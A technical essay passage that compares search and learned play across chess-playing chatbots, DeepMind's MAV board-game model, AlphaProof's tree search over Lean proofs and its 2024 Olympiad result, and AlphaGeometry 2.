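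A later system gives the defenders some support. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built on a language model that also handles images. Training by imitation made it capable, but it rarely recovered from mistakes, so its developers added reinforcement learning, in which it practised the tasks itself. It then matched or beat specialist systems on many benchmarks. In a simulated task where a robot has to pick up objects, it succeeded 83% of the time in unfamiliar scenes, more often than a specialist that had access to the simulator's exact state. Gato had no such practice, so the result does not show that a larger model would have caught up by imitation alone.

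### Chatbots and the rules of chess

General chatbots are a harder test of the forecast about scale. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates that the leading models have about a thousand times as many parameters as the paper's own 4-billion-parameter model, which would make them over a thousand times larger than Gato.

Even large early chatbots played chess poorly. In Saplin's *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, no general chat model had yet won a game against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. *LLM CHESS* (2025) still tested over 50 models against a random player first. Only the promising ones then played a chess engine, set to levels from 250 to 1,375 on chess.com's rating scale.

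Many of the failures concerned the rules rather than strategy. *Magnus Becomes Latest GM To Take On AI* reports that in 2025 the former world champion Magnus Carlsen played ChatGPT without looking at a board and called off the game when it attempted an illegal rook capture. Published rates of illegal moves vary widely, partly because researchers count them differently. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts answers that are not valid chess notation as illegal moves. These made up 14.4% of the answers from Claude Opus but only 0.07% of those from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. *ChessArena* (2025) counts unreadable answers separately and tests how models perform when given a list of the legal moves.

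| Model in *ChessArena* | List of legal moves | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

OpenAI's o3 did very poorly here, almost entirely because the testing program could not read its answers. In another mode of play, 90.6% of its answers were legal moves. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small language model with extra chess training, still broke the rules in almost a third of its answers when it was not given a list of legal moves. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that providing such a list raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, but the document names the chatbot Claude as its author, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

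An external search program that knows the rules of chess could supply the list of legal moves at every node, which makes the problem of illegal moves easy to fix. A model that searches internally does not get this help and may use computation on positions that cannot occur.

### How well they play

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind run the largest series of chess games between general models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions. A model receives the position and all earlier moves as text, with no tools and no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it is told only that the move is invalid, and it loses the game after four failed attempts in a row. Each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each colour.

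Among models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a rating of 1,325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview (1,297), o3 (1,009), GPT-5.2 (933) and Grok 4 (773). Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236. The scale sets the weakest model to 0, so these ratings cannot be compared with human ratings, but the differences between them can still be used to estimate expected scores. According to Chessdom, o3 won Kaggle's first chess exhibition in August 2025. Half a year later, its expected score against Gemini 3 Pro Preview was only about 14%, based on these ratings.

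Claude Opus 4.5 would score about 1% against o3, although it is the newer model. More capable general models are evidently not always better at chess, and their strength may depend heavily on how much chess each company includes in the training. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the games and found that the models were roughly level in the early moves but far apart by the middle of the game. Many books and websites cover opening moves, so memory could account for much of that early equality.

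Bhaskar and colleagues compared models with people by estimating the models' ratings on the scale that the website Lichess uses for blitz, a fast form of chess. Each model played four games against each of eight rated opponents. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2,071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 2,201, compared with 2,730 for the median grandmaster, against whom Gemini would be expected to score about 5%. Even if every opponent were evenly matched, chance alone would leave a margin of about 120 points either way after 32 games, so it is uncertain which model is stronger.

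The rating scale and test conditions also affect the result. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 265 models on a leaderboard in Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), but its rating of 1,869 was over 300 points below the Lichess estimate. Puzzles are not a reliable substitute for full games. When the research group Epoch AI gave chess puzzles to human players, players rated 2,400 and 2,035 each solved 15, while one rated 2,265 solved 10.

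Even the highest of these estimates is far from superhuman. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". The general models have improved from losing to opponents that move at random to playing at the level of strong club players, without an engine. But their ratings do not measure broad training alone, because such models write out reasoning before they move, and comparing candidate moves in that reasoning is a form of internal search. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, instead credits the Gemini models with pattern recognition and "intuition" in place of calculation. Gato is the cleaner case of broad training without search because it did not write out reasoning before moving.

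Specialised training still gives a model far more strength for its size. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the chess network Leela, with 240 million parameters, plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. They connected it to a small language model to make Queen, a program that explains its moves. In each round of training, Queen analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into one explanation and learned to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697, well above the chatbots' ratings, although it could draw on Leela's knowledge of chess and had Stockfish to filter out bad moves.

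Search added 2,130 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network in Go. A chatbot rated 2,200 at chess would need perhaps half that gain to pass the best human players, but it doesn't come with the exact rules or the trained value function that guided AlphaGo Zero's search.

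## One language model searching four board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, MAV ("multi-action-value"), that supplies a search with both the rules of a game and a value function. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, released the work in December 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and plays chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Chess960 starts from one of 960 arrangements of the back-row pieces, which makes memorized openings much less useful. The team tested MAV without search, with external search and with internal search.

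MAV is a language model only in a limited sense. It has the architecture of Google's Gemini models and reads and writes text tokens, but its weights started out random and its training text contained only game positions, moves and evaluations, so it cannot converse. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding ordinary language to a larger model of the same kind, but they did not try it. MAV is broader than AlphaZero's networks, which each played one game, but far narrower than the generalist models that Legg and Hassabis had in mind.

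### Three jobs in one model

A request to MAV starts with commands that specify the game and the outputs wanted, followed by a board, written with one token per square, and possibly a move. In a single call, MAV first outputs the board after the move, as a world model would. It then lists the legal moves with a value for each, as a value function would, and finally gives the best move, as a policy would. If the game is over, it outputs the result instead of a list.

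MAV made very few mistakes about the rules of chess. On positions from puzzles on the website Lichess, 99.9% of its chosen moves were legal, and its updated boards were correct 100% of the time after rounding. On randomly generated boards that would never come up in a normal game, both figures were 99.6%. If errors at that rate were independent, MAV would still have the right board after ten moves about 96% of the time. The team shuffled the order of the moves in each list during training, which may partly explain this reliability. With a fixed order, a model that skipped a legal move could not go back and add it, and it might learn to rely on the values it had already written for earlier moves.

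The values came from existing game engines. Stockfish scores chess positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the team converted these scores to winning chances with a formula from Lichess:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 97.5%. The team divided the range from 0% to 100% into 64 classes, each with its own token. If the classes are equally wide, each covers about 1.6 percentage points, and a one-pawn advantage falls in the 38th.

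Estimating a value thus becomes the same task as predicting the next word, and MAV produces a probability for each of the 64 tokens instead of a single number. For a quiet rook move in one position, MAV put most of the probability on winning chances of 40–45%. For a risky bishop sacrifice in the same position, which Stockfish considered best, it gave substantial probability to low, even and high chances. The program can score a move by its most probable value or by the probability-weighted average of all 64 values. Averaging added 48 rating points in chess. In a nearly level position, a draw may be the most probable result of many moves, and only the average shows which of them offers better winning chances.

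Winning positions caused a different problem. When a dozen moves all have a winning chance close to 100%, a program that chooses moves only by these values can shuffle its pieces around without ever giving checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had this problem with an earlier chess transformer and let Stockfish choose among such moves. MAV learned to output the move Stockfish would choose, so it can finish a game without outside help.

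### External search

In the external version, a separate program runs MCTS and calls MAV at most once per simulation. When the search reaches an untried move, the program sends MAV the current position and the move. MAV returns the next position with its legal moves and their values, and the program uses the highest value as the estimate for the new node. Like MuZero's search, this one never consults the rules of chess, but MAV writes out a board that anyone can check, whereas MuZero used lists of numbers.

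The program derives the policy from the values. It shares 95% of the probability among the five best moves, in proportion to e^(winning chance / 0.1), and spreads the other 5% evenly over all legal moves. Suppose a position has 35 legal moves and the best five have winning chances of 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%. The first then gets a probability of 41%, the fifth gets 6%, and each of the 30 remaining moves gets 0.14%. Under the first section's assumptions, the search would need about 78,000 simulations to try a move with a probability of 0.14%, and the team never ran more than 2,000. If those assumptions are roughly right for MAV, its search mostly chose among five moves in each position.

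A language model can also return text that makes no sense. For each game, the team wrote a parser, a small program that turns MAV's text into a position and a list of moves with their values. If the text breaks the expected format, the parser fails, and the program gives that node a value of −∞ so that the search avoids it from then on. This catches only format errors. If MAV put a knight on the wrong square but formatted the board correctly, the search would continue from a position that could not have arisen. Such mistakes were evidently rare in chess, but the check would be much less useful in a field where the model often makes plausible mistakes about what follows from a step.

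Time was a larger difficulty, because one call to MAV takes far longer than one evaluation by AlphaZero's network. The program therefore runs 16 simulations at once. To keep them from all following the same path, it temporarily adds to the visit counts of the steps each simulation has taken, which reduces the exploration bonus of those steps for the others. The added count is largest at the new node and halves at each level towards the root, down to a minimum of two. Each simulation still starts without the results of the others in its batch, and the team found that the program always played better with smaller batches.

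### Internal search

For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on a mixture of 60% original data and 40% search trees, which they built with Stockfish's evaluations and wrote out as text. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider in each position (the breadth) and how many moves ahead to look (the depth). MAV then writes its best few moves, the position after each, the best replies there, and so on. At the end of each branch, it carries the value back towards the root, assuming that both players choose the moves that are best for themselves. This is minimax search, the method traditional chess engines use, done within a single call to the model.

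In one example with a search breadth of three and a depth of one, MAV initially ranked the wrong move first. After writing out the positions one move ahead, it switched to the only winning move. In a sample of 5,980 positions, MAV produced a search tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

Both versions played better with more computation. External search needs another model call for each new position, but its tree can become very large because the separate program stores it. Internal search needs only one call, but the whole tree has to fit into the text that the model can handle at once. The largest tree the team tested in play had a breadth of four and a depth of two, which allows at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions. One more level would raise the maximum to 85. Trees with a breadth of five and a depth of three, which can have up to 156 positions, were too long even for the training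 data.

External search can also adapt as it runs, because each simulation's result affects where the next one goes. It soon stops exploring a bad move. In internal search, the prompt fixes the shape of the tree beforehand, and MAV uses as many tokens on a move that has turned out to lose as on a promising one. General language models that learn to reason before they answer aren't restricted to a fixed tree, so MAV's results are limited evidence about how well they search internally.

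It is hard to tell whether internal or external search gains more strength from the same amount of computation. The internal search had not learned to find the quickest wins and sometimes moved aimlessly when it was winning, so the team stopped its games as soon as either side led by 1,200 centipawns, which meant it didn't have to finish won games. The comparison also matters less because the external search could examine about a hundred times as many positions.

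### What the search added in chess

The team estimated ratings from a tournament of 14,689 chess games between versions of MAV, Stockfish at various strengths, the transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues, and a basic MCTS program that judges positions by random play. Stockfish had two seconds per move. The expected scores below are calculated from these ratings.

| Player | Estimated Elo | Average time per move | Expected score against MAV without search |
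|---|---|---|---|
| MAV without search | 2,923 | one call | 50% |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2,988 | 40 seconds | 59% |
| MAV, 250 simulations | 3,088 | 114 seconds | 72% |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3,131 | 187 seconds | 77% |
| MAV, 1,000 simulations | 3,157 | 378 seconds | 79% |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3,209 | 729 seconds | 84% |
| Stockfish, strongest setting | 3,474 | 2 seconds | 96% |

With 2,000 simulations, the search added 286 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the same model without search. On the team's internal scale, which compares the players only with one another, the gain was 340 points and the expected score was 88%.

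Search improves MAV's play but takes a lot of time. At 2,000 simulations, MAV takes just over 12 minutes per move, so its moves in a 40-move game take about eight hours in total. From 100 to 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points on average. If that rate continued, MAV would need roughly 70,000 simulations and more than seven hours per move to match Stockfish at two seconds per move.

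Using a larger model added strength with less extra computation per move than search did. The team also trained a version of MAV with 1 billion parameters, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version was 55 points stronger when both chose moves by the most probable class. Searching with 100 simulations added 65 points but took about a hundred times the computation, while the larger model took less than three times as much per call. The larger model had also trained for longer, but training happens only once. This fits the trade-off between training and search that Jones measured in Hex.

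Search had added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's network, over seven times as much. The two gains come from different games and rating scales, and strong chess players draw often, which keeps their ratings close together. AlphaGo Zero could also run about 20,000 simulations in its five seconds. Another likely reason is that MAV's training labels already contained the results of much deeper searches, which left less for a short search to add. Stockfish spent at least a second on each chess position in the training data, enough to examine several hundred thousand positions, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned from searches of 1,600 simulations.

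### Is it grandmaster level?

Schultz and colleagues claim that MAV with external search plays chess at grandmaster level. FIDE, the international chess federation, requires a rating of 2,500 for the grandmaster title, and no human has reached 2,900 on its scale. If the table's ratings are taken literally, MAV would be superhuman even without search.

Schultz and colleagues anchored these ratings to Stockfish's ratings in blitz games between computers. They are not FIDE ratings, and an Elo rating is meaningful only among players who compete with one another. The team also warns that its estimates for MAV with search are not accurate, because MAV with search is too slow to play at blitz speed.

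The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues allows a better comparison between MAV and human players. It has 270 million parameters, uses no search, and earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Schultz and colleagues count as grandmaster level. In the tournament it was rated 2,926, almost the same as MAV without search, at 2,923. The claim that MAV plays at grandmaster level is therefore plausible for fast games, even without search. These ratings don't show how MAV would do against people in slow games, where people make fewer mistakes.

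There is little direct evidence from games against people. Schultz and colleagues print only one game with a human opponent, a player with a FIDE rating of 1,990 who lost to MAV playing without search in July 2024. They thank the grandmasters Bogdan-Daniel Deac and Dharshan Kumaran for playing test games but do not report the results. With 2,000 simulations, MAV was about level with Stockfish's second-highest setting, and engines of roughly that strength have been better than any human player for years. MAV is therefore probably superhuman at chess when it has 12 minutes per move, but this is an inference from games between programs.

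Schultz and colleagues also write that MAV considers about as many moves per decision as a human does, between 100 and 1,000, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero. The comparison depends on what is counted, because MAV evaluates every legal move in the new position in each simulation, so 1,000 simulations can produce some 35,000 evaluations. MAV also learned from 3.1 billion positions analysed by Stockfish, which no human grandmaster has done.

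### Chess960, Connect Four and Hex

The search helped in the other games too. In Chess960, 2,000 simulations added 324 points on the internal scale, close to the 340 in chess. In Connect Four, even 100 simulations added 244 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 80%, and 1,000 simulations added 401. In Hex, 500 simulations added 335.

The gains from search in Connect Four and Hex are probably somewhat overstated. In those games, the team tested MAV without search only by choosing moves based on the most probable class, while the versions with search used the average over the classes. In chess and Chess960, switching to the average alone added 50 to 65 points on the internal scale.

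MAV without search was also weak at Connect Four, where it was only 98 points above the basic MCTS program, compared with 713 points in Hex and over 1,300 in chess. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the games explains the difference but say that this needs more research. Connect Four is simple enough for random play to give a useful idea of who is winning, but random play is a very poor guide in chess.

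Hex is an exception to the claim that MAV plays without a game engine. The team had not trained the final model well enough to keep track of a Hex board, so an engine supplied the legal moves and next positions and determined when a game had ended, while MAV served only as the policy and value function.

MAV and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues were equally strong in ordinary chess, but MAV was 70 points ahead in Chess960, perhaps because it had trained on 1.2 billion Chess960 positions. Although the pieces move the same way in both games, the different starting arrangement may have been enough to make separate training data worthwhile. Schultz and colleagues do not report how models trained on a single game would have performed, so it is unknown whether learning chess made MAV any better at Hex.

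### Learning without an engine's labels

Labelling MAV's chess data took about a century of Stockfish's computing time, at a minimum of one second per position. The Hex labels came from the engine neurobenzene, which also generated the positions by playing 12 million games against itself. For Connect Four, the team used Fhourstones, a program that can compute the perfect move. MAV can at best equal Fhourstones, and in chess MAV's strongest version would score about 18% against Stockfish at full strength. Search closed about half the gap between MAV and the engine that labelled its training data.

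Schultz and colleagues did not run a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's. In principle, they could have trained MAV on the visit counts from its external search and repeated the process, using only the rules of chess to determine who won. But generating millions of games would have been extremely slow at 12 minutes per move, or even at 40 seconds.

Another model's results suggest how much the labels help. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a 50-million-parameter model that learned chess from the written moves of a few million games, without any engine's evaluations. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time but reached a rating of only about 1,300. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations, reached 2,895. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because that transformer was also over five times as large and the two ratings may not be on the same scale.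 Labels can also come from sources other than Stockfish. According to *Mixture of Masters*, transformers with up to 240 million parameters became stronger still after training on AlphaZero-style self-play games.

Researchers have also begun to connect chess models with ordinary language. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess transformer that adapts its style of play to a written description, with the aim of controlling style rather than playing as well as possible. It is trained on pairs in which the same human game appears once with a description that fits and once with one that doesn't. *CHSM8* also describes C1, a 4-billion-parameter language model trained first on expert explanations and then by reinforcement learning. C1 solves 48.1% of its chess problems, more than most open models and many commercial ones.

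Schultz and colleagues suggest that their combination of search and domain knowledge could work beyond board games. They say it required large amounts of recorded play and reliable engines to evaluate each position. They consider it an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation.

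## AlphaProof: tree search over formal proofs

Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, which are as strict as the rules of chess, but no equivalent of Stockfish to score half-finished proofs. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned its own policy and value function by searching for proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Silver, Schrittwieser and Hassabis, described the system in Nature sixteen months after it solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students.

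### Proving as a game for one player

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user states it and then enters tactics, which are short commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean displays the available hypotheses and the open goals after every tactic. When no goals are left, Lean's kernel checks that the whole proof follows from the axioms. Users can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

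Hubert and colleagues treat proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position is the proof state Lean displays, and a move is a tactic. Lean is also an exact world model, because it either executes the tactic and returns the new goals or rejects it. The game ends when the program finds a proof or runs out of time. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so the value function in effect estimates how many more tactics a proof needs. AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement.

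Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets people leave gaps in unfinished proofs, and AlphaProof rejects any tactic that uses it. The team also ran every finished proof through the standard Lean program and checked that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms. These checks matter because a program that tries millions of tactics is likely to find any loophole in its verifier.

The more of a proof a single tactic can complete, the fewer moves ahead the search has to look. For example, Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof has two main steps, which are to apply a library theorem about weighted averages and then to call an automated tactic for inequalities, giving it a few hints.

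Proofs are still harder to search than board games in some ways. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier prover built at Meta, points out that the number of possible tactics is unlimited. A tactic can also leave several goals that must all be proved, whereas a chess program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. A weak chess move does not necessarily lose the game, but a bad tactic often produces an unprovable goal, and the search may then waste much of its computation on it.

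### When every branch has to succeed

Lample and colleagues use a short proof to show why the tree needs a new kind of node. The theorem is that, for natural numbers n, m and k, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k.

| Tactic | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| Start an induction on k | Base case: n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Induction step: if n + k ≤ m + k, then n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 |
| In the base case, cite the hypothesis n ≤ m | Nothing in the base case |
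| In the induction step, apply a library theorem that removes the 1 from both sides | n + k ≤ m + k |
| Cite the assumption of the induction step | Nothing |

In a Go tree, the branches below a position are alternatives, and the player needs only one that works. Different tactics for the same goal are also alternatives, but a proof by induction requires both the base case and the induction step. A search that treated these two as alternatives would stop after proving the base case, which is just the hypothesis, and mark the theorem as proved.

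AlphaProof therefore adds what Hubert and colleagues call an AND node wherever a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals. The node is solved only when all its subgoals are. Its value is the lowest of the subgoals' values, which is the value of the longest branch. Here the base case needs one more tactic (−1) and the induction step needs two (−2), so the AND node's value is −2. The induction tactic subtracts another 1, which gives the theorem a value of −3, although the proof contains four tactics.

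Hubert and colleagues chose to measure a proof by its longest branch because this rewards splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty, though they acknowledge that adding up the branches would have been more natural. Suppose that one tactic leaves two subgoals needing ten and two further steps, and another leaves two subgoals needing seven each. The second proof needs 14 steps in total and the first needs 12, but AlphaProof ranks the second higher because its longest branch has seven steps instead of ten.

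Lample and colleagues instead interpreted values as probabilities and multiplied them. If ten subgoals each have an independent 90% chance of being provable, the chance that all ten are provable is about 35%. Under AlphaProof's rule, ten equally long subgoals are no worse than one. That rule ignores the added risk of having many subgoals, but it also does not penalize a proof for a few trivial side conditions.

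At an AND node, AlphaProof's search favours the unsolved subgoal that looks hardest, because any work on the others is wasted if that one turns out to be impossible.

### Sampling from unlimited moves

AlphaZero's network gives a probability to every legal move, which is impossible when a move can be any text that Lean accepts. AlphaProof's network instead generates tactics the way a language model generates sentences. When the search reaches a new position, it samples six tactics from the network, tries each in Lean and discards those that fail. If two tactics lead to the same position, it keeps one, preferring short and fast tactics.

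The search chooses among the surviving tactics with a version of the formula from the first section. It converts the estimated number of remaining steps, T, into a score of 0.99^(T−1), which is 1 for one step, 0.91 for ten and 0.37 for a hundred. The policy's probabilities have very little influence at this stage because the search raises them to the power 1/200. A tactic that was a hundred times as probable as another gets an exploration bonus only about 2% larger. The policy mainly determines which tactics enter the tree, and the search then uses the value function to choose which of them to pursue.

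The search samples six more tactics at positions it visits often enough. According to the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, this happens after about 2,150 visits, if the initial six tactics count as one round of sampling. The team often tested AlphaProof with 4,000 simulations in total. In such a search, few positions beyond the first would get a second round of sampling.

This differs significantly from Go. In the first section's example, the search was certain to try a move with a 5% probability after 64 simulations. A tactic with the same probability has only a 26% chance of being among six samples. If it is missing, further simulations below that position cannot make up for it. Running several independent searches helps because each draws new samples.

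AlphaProof also never has to commit to a move. A Go program plays a move, waits for the reply and starts a new search, but a prover can keep a single tree until it finds a complete proof. It can return to an early tactic after exploring thousands of positions in other branches.

### How AlphaProof learned

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a prover cannot start from random weights. Lample and colleagues note that it would never produce a valid tactic. The AlphaProof team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, repeating the data about fifty times. They then trained it on about 300,000 pairs of positions and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. These pairs taught it Lean's syntax and gave the value function its first estimates of how many steps a proof has left.

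The network has 3 billion parameters, about as many as MAV. The table in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists this figure, although some secondary accounts give 30 billion.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practice on. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs a new statement each time, and people had written few in Lean. The team trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. It translated about 1 million problems, each in several ways, to produce about 80 million formal ones. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, 60% of its translations were correct, ranging from 81% in algebra to 33% in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. Wrong translations are still useful for practice because each is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try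 to prove or disprove.

In the main phase of reinforcement learning, AlphaProof repeatedly attempted these problems. For each attempt, a scheduler chose at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof. The scheduler favoured problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed more simulations after failures, from 250 up to 16,000. The network then trained on the proofs and disproofs from these searches, and human examples from Mathlib made up 10% of the mix.

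AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains its policy only on the tactics that appear in finished proofs, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy learned from visit shares even in games it lost. Lample and colleagues had compared similar options for their prover. It proved 37.5% of a set of 160 identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x), when it trained on search statistics as AlphaZero does, and 78.1% when it trained only on the shortest proofs of the goals it had solved. The drawback of discarding failures is that AlphaProof's value function learns how long successful proofs are but gets no direct examples of dead ends.

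Learning from the searches also helped Lample and colleagues' prover far more than repeating the searches did. In their largest experiment with the identities, the prover solved 91.3% at least once while it was learning. A version trained only on artificial examples, and not on its own searches, never solved more than 36%, even with a similar number of attempts.

AlphaProof's main phase took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days.

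### Search compared with further training

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts had written in Lean. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems. Formal-imo has 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and PutnamBench-test has 189 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

| AlphaProof's computation per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
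|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The prover of Lample and colleagues had solved 41% of miniF2F-test in 2022. By 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had reached 88.9%, but it solved only 5.3% of PutnamBench-test. AlphaProof with two minutes of search was far ahead of it there. (The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable, because the team had corrected faulty problems in its copy.)

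Increasing the search from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours, 360 times as much, raised the share of problems solved by 10.5 percentage points on formal-imo and 11.5 on PutnamBench-test. The gain varied widely by subject. The share of IMO problems solved rose from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's ratings, these figures do not measure the network's strength without search, because even the two-minute runs include some.

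Training reduced the amount of search needed. The final network solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more simulations. In Jones's experiments with Hex, search could make up for less training at a fairly steady rate. In theorem proving, extra search seems to stop making up for less training at some point, perhaps because an early network rarely proposes the necessary tactic.

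The largest gains came from test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof trains on the particular problem it is trying to solve. Gemini first writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations, and potentially useful lemmas. It then builds on the promising variants for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof's network then goes through the same training loop as before, but only on the problem and its variants. Unlike search, this changes the network's weights.

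With 500 TPU days per problem, test-time training added 14.6 points on formal-imo and 16.7 on PutnamBench-test compared with 12 TPU hours of search. Hubert and colleagues write that it often finds proofs that more search alone could not. But it used a thousand times as much computation as the search, and their main results don't include a comparison at equal computation. Search had gained about 4 points for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a thousand times more computation would have brought search alone to about 56% on formal-imo and 53% on PutnamBench-test, two or three points below test-time training. Search may well level off long before that, for the same reason that held back the early networks, but we would need a direct comparison to know.

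The 258 problems in formal-imo also took more compute than the whole main phase of reinforcement learning. At 500 TPU days each, they used about 129,000 TPU days.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Old competition problems are an imperfect test, because the web text used in pretraining may have contained discussions of their solutions. The team excluded Lean code from that text and removed similar problems from the later training data. The 2024 IMO problems could not have been in the training data, because the team froze the system before they came out.

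People and other models did part of the work. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also succeeded on the three that AlphaProof solved, so the human help was probably not decisive. Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. In problem 2, for example, the task is to find all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). Lean can check an answer only after it has been proposed, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidates for each of these problems. The correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

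AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. It did not solve problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range.

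This result was not superhuman. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants scored at least 29 points, enough for gold. The contestants were school students, not the world's best mathematicians, and they had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the system took up to three days. AlphaProof would have finished none of its three proofs within the contestants' time limit.

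The result was still far better than earlier systems had achieved, but its pattern was unusual. Only five contestants solved problem 6, the hardest of the competition, and one would normally expect a student who could do that to make progress on the combinatorics problems too. AlphaProof was also weak at combinatorics in the benchmarks. Even with 500 TPU days per problem, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems from past IMOs, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. One likely cause is that combinatorics is hard to express in Lean. The automatic translator did worst in that subject, and the experts failed to formalize problem 5 on the first day.

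The result may not be fully repeatable. One of AlphaProof's developers opened a thread about the Nature paper on the Lean community's forum (Wieser, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, 2025). In February 2026, a reader asked there why a chart in the paper marks problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. No one had replied by the end of that month. The chart may show a later run than the one in July 2024, which would mean that AlphaProof failed to solve a problem it had solved before.

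### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof did not attempt the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked concepts that olympiad geometry needs, such as inscribed circles. AlphaGeometry 2 has its own formal language for geometry and a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to the known facts until it can deduce nothing new. Many problems require adding a point or line to the original figure, which the rules cannot do. A language model proposes these additions, and the engine runs again after each one.

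In problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on one of the lines so that AEB was a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles, from which the engine could derive the result. The system finished within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version of the problem.

AlphaGeometry2's search tree has one node for each construction tried. The system uses beam search instead of MCTS, keeping only a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system runs several such trees in parallel, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide. When an attempt fails, the system stores any facts the engine proved about the original figure so that the other trees can use them.

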